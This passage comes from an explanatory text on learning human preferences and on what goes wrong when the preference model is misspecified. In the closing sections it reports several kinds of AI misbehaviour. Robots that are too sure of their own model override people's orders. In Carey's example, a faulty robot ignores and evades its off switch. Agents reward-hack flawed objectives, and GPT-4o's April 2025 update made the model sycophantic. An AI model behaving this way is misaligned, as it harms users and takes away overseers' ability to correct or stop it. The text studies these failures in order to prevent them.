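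When people could decline to choose in the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, 46% said at least once that they had no preference, though they did so for only 9% of questions. In earlier work on indecision, McElfresh and colleagues let people flip a coin between two kidney patients. They considered several motives for doing so, such as finding the patients too similar, or thinking that both deserve the kidney or that neither does. A model of preferences that treats every coin flip as a tie would not distinguish between these motives.

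Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put questions from the human studies to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models almost never chose to flip a coin, and rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The models usually agreed with people when one patient was clearly favoured, but weighed individual features differently. Most people gave youth more weight than light drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. In controversial cases, models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to time on the waiting list.

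People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers to 14 basic questions, compared with 0.2–6.2% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues defend the fairness of comparing one model with many people, who naturally disagree with each other. They argue that a hospital would probably use a single model for all its cases, so the same fixed pattern of choices would apply to every patient.

Training a small model, Qwen-3-14B, on 3,960 choices by 132 people raised the share of those people's other choices that it predicted correctly from 58.0% to 76.7%. However, a simple decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 77.6%, and its rules would be much easier for a committee to inspect. Trained language models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person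 had flipped a coin. The models in this study are now old, so the study is better evidence of what to test for than of how current models would decide.

### When the patient can no longer answer

Sometimes the missing preference is the patient's own, as when a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't say whether they want to be on a ventilator. Relatives usually speak for them and are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies that asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their relatives or chosen representatives to guess the answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time.

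Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on material about the individual patient, such as their writing, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on several of the kidney studies above, discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

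Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that the original predictor relies on statistics about similar people, which he considers the wrong kind of evidence for what an individual wants. A personalised version would be less open to this objection because it draws on the patient's own words. But the patient's emails may contain nothing about ventilators, and people often write to make an impression.

A predictor is also hard to test because the patients who need it can't confirm its predictions. Researchers can test it on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. But if those answers were as unstable as the controversial choices about kidneys, even a predictor that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong about 14% of the time. Healthy people may also be mistaken about how they would feel after years of illness.

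Some patients would rather have their family decide, even if the family might guess wrong more often than a tool would. A tool that advises relatives could respect that wish, but one that replaced them would override it.

### Can a survey justify a moral policy?

Defenders of these methods point out that someone has to set the priorities. Committees already do so for kidney exchanges, often through a process that outsiders can't follow. Noothigattu and colleagues add that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, and that self-driving cars will have to make decisions before the debate is settled. Their paper proposes using society's opinion as an approximation of those principles.

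They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may give better moral judgements than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes it even more likely to be wrong.

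This argument also assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Without that assumption, the case for a survey has to be that people deserve a say in the rules they live under, so it matters a great deal who answers. The COVID-19 survey's participants were 82% white, and 78% were under 40, although the policies they judged mostly affected older people. The kidney surveys did not specifically recruit patients waiting for a transplant.

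*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a system built on Moral Machine answers would build the respondents' biases into cars. Designers could leave out race and ethnicity, but that would itself be an ethical choice, and the result would be neither an accurate picture of the culture nor grounded in ethics. The kidney study has a similar problem. The researchers kept only characteristics that more participants called acceptable than unacceptable as a basis for priority. This excluded race, which most participants rejected, but a more prejudiced group could have let it in.

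*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* distinguishes a score that represents preferences from the total utility that classical utilitarians want to maximise. A high score in the Moral Machine model means that respondents would rather spare someone. It doesn't measure how much welfare that person's survival would produce. This weakens the defence that the system is ethical because it maximises utility.

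*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how to tell whether such a system's decisions are moral. Researchers often test machines on dilemmas like these, and the Moral Machine results could serve as a benchmark. But even if a car's choices matched every answer, that would show only that it can predict survey responses.

Legal limits can protect people from a biased majority, but they may conflict with what the majority wants. Participants in the Moral Machine survey tended to spare the young, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by age. Designers who follow the commission must go against the survey results, so they need a justification other than public preference.

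Freedman and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by giving the survey a small role. The designers set the rule that more transplants are always better, and public opinion only breaks ties that the software would otherwise settle arbitrarily. Weights that the public supports are easier to defend than arbitrary ones, but so is a lottery, which would give the 70-year-old and the heavy drinker the same chance as everyone else. Some people choose a coin flip when a survey offers it.

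## What happens when the preference model is wrong?

An agent's model of what someone wants can be wrong in at least four ways. Whether asking more questions would help depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Example with the flats | Would more questions of the same kind correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers | The person picks flat B by accident | Yes, if mistakes are independent and the agent allows for them |
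| Wrong response model | The agent reads a standard gamble literally and sets w to 0.7, but the person distorts probabilities and their w is 0.53 | No, the person would give the same answer again |
| Missing attribute | The person hates noise, and the agent scores only commute and rent | No |
| Use outside the data | The agent learned w when the person went to the office daily, and they now work from home | No, the agent has to ask about the new situation |

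All of these except noisy answers are misspecifications, meaning errors in the form of a model that more data of the same kind will not correct. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a version of this distinction for systems that can't observe everything relevant, such as a user's real goals. One part of its limit on the error in the learned utilities shrinks towards zero as people make more comparisons. Another part comes from the system's inaccurate model of what it can't observe, and more comparisons don't remove it.

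### When asking leaves the person worse off

If an agent knows how often answers are wrong, asking a question can't make its decisions worse on average, because it can ignore the answer. But an agent that trusts answers too much may do worse on average than if it hadn't asked.

Suppose the agent asks "A or B?" with every w equally likely, and the person picks A. As before, an agent that trusts the answer recommends flat A and expects a utility of 0.75. But suppose that answers are right only with probability q, however close the call. When the answer is right, w averages 0.75, and when it is wrong, w averages 0.25. Flat A is then really worth

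q × 0.75 + (1 − q) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.5q

| Answers that are right | What the agent expects from A | What A is worth on average | Compared with flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

If the agent had not asked, it would have recommended flat C, which is worth 0.60. Asking therefore leaves the person worse off if fewer than 70% of answers are right. An agent that knew q was 60% would have stayed with C after hearing the answer.

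The damage also depends on which people make the mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model with T = 0.5, 72% of answers to this question are right, so the formula would give flat A a value of 0.61. Its actual value is 0.64, as calculated earlier, because most mistakes come from people whose w is near 0.5, who lose little by getting the wrong one of A and B. A misunderstood question can do more harm because it can lead someone with a strong preference to answer wrongly.

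### Small errors, and one large one

Fairly accurate estimates are good enough if they are accurate for every option. Let u(x) be the true utility of option x and û(x) the agent's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The agent chooses x̂, the option with the highest estimate, while the best option is really x*. Then:

1. The best option is worth at most ε more than its estimate, so u(x*) ≤ û(x*) + ε.
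2. The agent preferred x̂, so û(x*) ≤ û(x̂).
3. The estimate for x̂ is at most ε too high, so û(x̂) ≤ u(x̂) + ε.

Together, these give u(x*) ≤ u(x̂) + 2ε, so the person's regret is at most 2ε, however many options there are. For example, if w is 0.65 and the agent estimates 0.58, its utilities for flats A and B are wrong by 0.07 and its utility for C is right. It recommends C, and the person loses 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.14.

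Developers can rarely check every option, so they usually measure the average error on a sample. A low average does not guarantee a good recommendation. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 flats and gets 999 exactly right. The best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining flat is a damp basement worth 0, but the agent scores it at 1. The average error is only 0.001, yet the agent recommends the basement, which is worth 0.9 less to the person than the best flat.

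This tends to happen because the agent searches for the highest score, and an overrated option is more likely than others to have it. Ordinary random errors have a similar effect, which grows as the agent searches more options. If 100 flats are all worth 0.6 and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.85. With 1,000 flats, it will average about 0.92.

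Researchers call the result over-optimisation, in which the agent keeps raising its score after the person has stopped benefiting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how this happens in language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of an early version's responses, and training for high scores then makes the responses less and less like the ones people judged. The proposed remedy is to refit the reward model regularly during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the language model now writes. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But developers must know how likely the early version was to write each response in the data, and reweighting can't supply evidence about responses the early version would never have written.

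Rare situations can cause the same trouble. Suppose a simple substitute for the true goal leads to the right behaviour in 999 of 1,000 training cases and to a loss of 1 in the other. An agent pursuing the substitute loses only 0.001 on average, so training that gets close to the best average may well produce this agent. If the exceptional case is common in real use, the agent will do badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising expected value permits this kind of failure. An agent that comes close to minimising its maximum expected regret must avoid it, because a single bad case makes maximum regret high. The designer still has to make sure training can produce such a case.

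### Attributes nobody mentioned

An agent can also do harm by improving exactly what its designer asked for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person whose utility increases with each of several attributes of the world. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps increasing the value of its objective as far as limited resources allow.

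Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the service's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Each of the four gets a score, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 3, 6 and 7, a total of 17.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Service's objective | True utility |
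|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service first improves things and then makes them worse than they were at the start, while its own objective rises throughout. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

Here the loss is limited because no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit under these assumptions:

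- Utility changes continuously and rises with every attribute, and so does the use of resources.
- Any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This is the case, roughly, if further gains in each attribute matter less and less compared with the resources they use.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The agent keeps the same objective and pursues it to the end.

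Under these assumptions, it makes no difference which attributes the designer leaves out or what method the agent uses to optimise.

The theorem is about agents that change the world, and an agent that only chooses among existing options can do less damage. If the agent with the three flats ignores noise, the most the person can lose is the difference between the best and worst flats. An agent that designed new flats could keep removing soundproofing to lower the rent.

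### How accurate must the response model be?

Nobody has a perfect model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks whether a nearly correct model is enough to infer those preferences. Its first result shows that it may not be when actions can vary continuously, as in steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour matches the agent's model as closely as you like, but whose preferences the agent gets badly wrong.

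To construct this person, they add a quirk to the agent's model. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, some prefer low numbers and others high ones, and the agent sees a single choice. Suppose also that the people who most strongly prefer low numbers are much more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around the one the agent saw. The interval can be so narrow that the quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour, but it still makes them by far the most likely people to have chosen that number. An agent that doesn't know about the quirk will conclude that someone else chose it.

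A real person is unlikely to be odd in exactly the places where the agent happens to have data. Hong and colleagues therefore prove a second result for people whose behaviour depends more smoothly on what they want:

average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the response model

The error in the response model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. The constant c is larger when behaviour reveals preferences more sharply. The main condition, strong log-concavity, rules out someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. When it holds, halving the error in the response model halves the limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

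Their experiments fitted the optimistic result. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events, cared too much about immediate rewards, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the agent's model closer to how people really flew, the agent got better at estimating where the players were trying to land.

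Each of these tasks had only one unknown, and the researchers assumed that a correct response model would identify it. That assumption leaves out the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which opposite preferences explain the same behaviour. A small error in the preferences can also lead to a large loss in a new environment that magnifies the error.

Ignoring a bias can be more harmful than the bias itself. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an agent that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than switching from one kind of irrationality to another. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An agent that assumes they have seen both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

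Misjudging how noisy a person's orders are is harmless for some agents. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that acts on whichever preferences best fit a person's past orders. If it assumes the wrong noise level, it misjudges every difference in utility by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. If a robot also uses a prior, the mistake can change its choice, because the assumed noise level determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

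### Too sure to take orders

Milli and colleagues model a robot that receives orders from a person and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model of the person's preferences is right, acting on its best estimate of them is on average at least as good as blind obedience, and better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders. If the robot's model leaves out a feature that matters to the person, the robot can do worse than if it had obeyed.

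Suppose the person tells an agent to book flat D, which is very quiet and scores 0.5 for both commute and rent. If the agent's model includes only commute and rent, D is worth 0.5 whatever w is, and flat C is worth 0.6. No value of w can explain the instruction, so the agent treats it as a mistake and books C. If the model included noise, the instruction would be evidence that the person values quiet.

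In simulations with ten features, robots missing some features obeyed less often than they should have and could leave the person worse off than a blindly obedient robot would. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also give the robot a way to notice that its model may lack a feature. Some set of preferences can usually explain a single order, so a robot that uses the best-fitting preferences should nearly always agree with a person's first order. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been the only one. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when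 features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Contradictory answers, which Adam and Destercke use to detect errors, are a similar warning.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the robot has no reason to suspect. As the off-switch calculations showed, a robot gains from deferring only if it thinks the person knows something it doesn't. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to calculate +54 instead of −50.

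A faulty robot expects more than 1 from the risky action in either case, so it takes that action whatever the person says. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is certain that it should continue. Carey then supposes that the software forces the robot to stop when told. The person can now order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

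A faulty robot will avoid the situation in which its off switch works if it can. Rewarding robots for switching off doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes working robots switch themselves off too. Carey also considers giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by stopping. This works if bypassing the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if bypassing it leaves the robot slightly better off.

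The earlier proofs that uncertain robots will defer don't apply here, because they assume that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on the whole preference model being free of errors. Milli and colleagues partly agree, since they also want robots to lean towards obedience while their models are poor, although *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the two papers as opposite sides of a debate about whether a robot's failure to defer is a feature or a bug. But Carey points out that a test for one kind of error leaves the robot just as unresponsive when it has another.

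### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. A well-known failure followed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in which OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

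OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

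A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, not whether the answer was true or good for them. Training then pushes the model toward answers that earn more approval. Pooling ratings from millions of users can also hide the people who are harmed most when the model agrees with them.

The checks before release mostly missed the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company relied on to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but such trials measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could miss much the same problems as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

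By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even if user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

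OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would catch flattery that users later regret, but not influence that changes what satisfies them, as in the example of Bob, who was pleased with conspiracy theories once he believed them.

The case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change. The update also altered how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds the same weakness in sycophancy research. Some kinds of sycophancy increase after training on human preferences, but most of the evidence is observational, and it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

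### Asking about what the teacher neglected

The best remedy depends on the kind of error. If the agent has the right list of attributes but poor evidence about some of them, it can ask about those. In an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee keeps the cup well away from a laptop but gives little thought to how close it gets to people. An ordinary agent would conclude that distance from people doesn't matter much, and would waste its first questions correcting that belief.

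Their robot first estimates which features the person neglected. It keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it seemed to learn about distance from people. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ in that distance, and explains what it is unsure about. In simulations, the movements it chose scored 13.0% higher on average than those of a standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten.

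Twelve people then tried four versions of the system. Discarding the misleading evidence and explaining the questions each improved what the robot learned, and the two worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what to value and told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test whether a robot can find the gaps in a real person's teaching. In some simulations, explanations helped at first and then made results worse. A person who focuses only on the neglected feature doesn't teach the robot how to balance it against the others.

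### Repairing the objective

Targeted questions can't reveal an attribute that isn't on the agent's list. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead let the agent pursue a flawed objective in simulation and ask people to judge the results. The method has four steps:

1. Train an agent to maximise the reward function that the designer wrote.
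2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference agent, such as one that imitates existing practice.
3. Learn a correction to the reward function, preferably by lowering the reward for behaviour it overrated.
4. Train the agent on the corrected function and repeat.

Over-optimisation is useful here, because the training finds the overrated behaviour and people then compare it with something more sensible. The researchers used four problems with known flaws:

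| Task | Flaw in the original objective | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | It rewarded average speed | Automated cars blocked an entrance so that others couldn't join |
| Pandemic policy | It ignored the political cost of lockdowns | It kept strict lockdowns when few people were infected |
| Insulin for diabetes | It put the cost of treatment first | It sacrificed the patient's health |
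| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes looked watered from the sprinkler | It never watered them all |

On all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from comparisons alone, and it generally needed fewer comparisons. After only two corrections, it was well ahead on every task except traffic.

A program made all the comparisons, using the true reward function and the same Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore tested whether the method could repair a bad objective when its response model was correct. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired function eventually made the results worse, so the function probably still overrated some behaviour. The correction also can't penalise anything not recorded in the agent's data.

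### Staying uncertain

An agent that keeps more possibilities open can correct some errors that a confident agent can't. The robot that discarded its conclusions about distance from people did this, as did the robots with extra features. But such agents usually have to ask more questions or make more cautious choices. Being unsure of w also doesn't help an agent handle noise unless its model includes noise.

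Gans (2026) makes a related case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* for keeping predictions separate from preferences. Suppose a developer trains a system to predict what living in each flat would be like, but rewards it only for predictions that matter to tenants who care about rent. The system may never learn to predict commuting times. If a tenant's weight w turns out to be 0.9, changing the weight won't supply the missing information. A system that had learned to predict both would need only the new weight.

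Gans proves that if building preferences into training reduces the value of learning more, then training for accurate probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards works at least as well for any goal. That condition can fail for some common ways of weighting errors. The result also assumes that people can use the probabilities well. Those who find them hard to interpret may do better with a system that has the preferences built in.

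### Choosing what can be undone

Reversible actions protect people even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Return to the agent that trusts an answer of "flat A" when only 60% of answers are right. If it signs a year's lease, the person gets 0.55 on average. Suppose it arranges a short trial instead, and a person who answered wrongly notices and moves to flat B, which lowers their utility by 0.05. The average is then

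0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.73

The trial is better than settling for flat C if moving lowers utility by less than 0.375, assuming that flat B is still available and the trial is short enough to ignore.

The evidence for having an agent leave unmentioned attributes unchanged is mostly theoretical. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent does this, and its objective correctly values the other attributes, any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

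They also consider letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the agent could do anything between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks, the person can guarantee an improvement by directing it to whatever currently matters most to them. In the content example, revenue and engagement were the right targets at first because their scores were low, but the designer would have had to change the objective once all four scores were equal. In theory, combining regular revisions with protection for the unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible outcome.

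All of this requires the person to notice what has changed and the agent not to obstruct them. Some consequences also outlast the action that caused them. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't reverse any decisions that users had already made on the newer version's advice.
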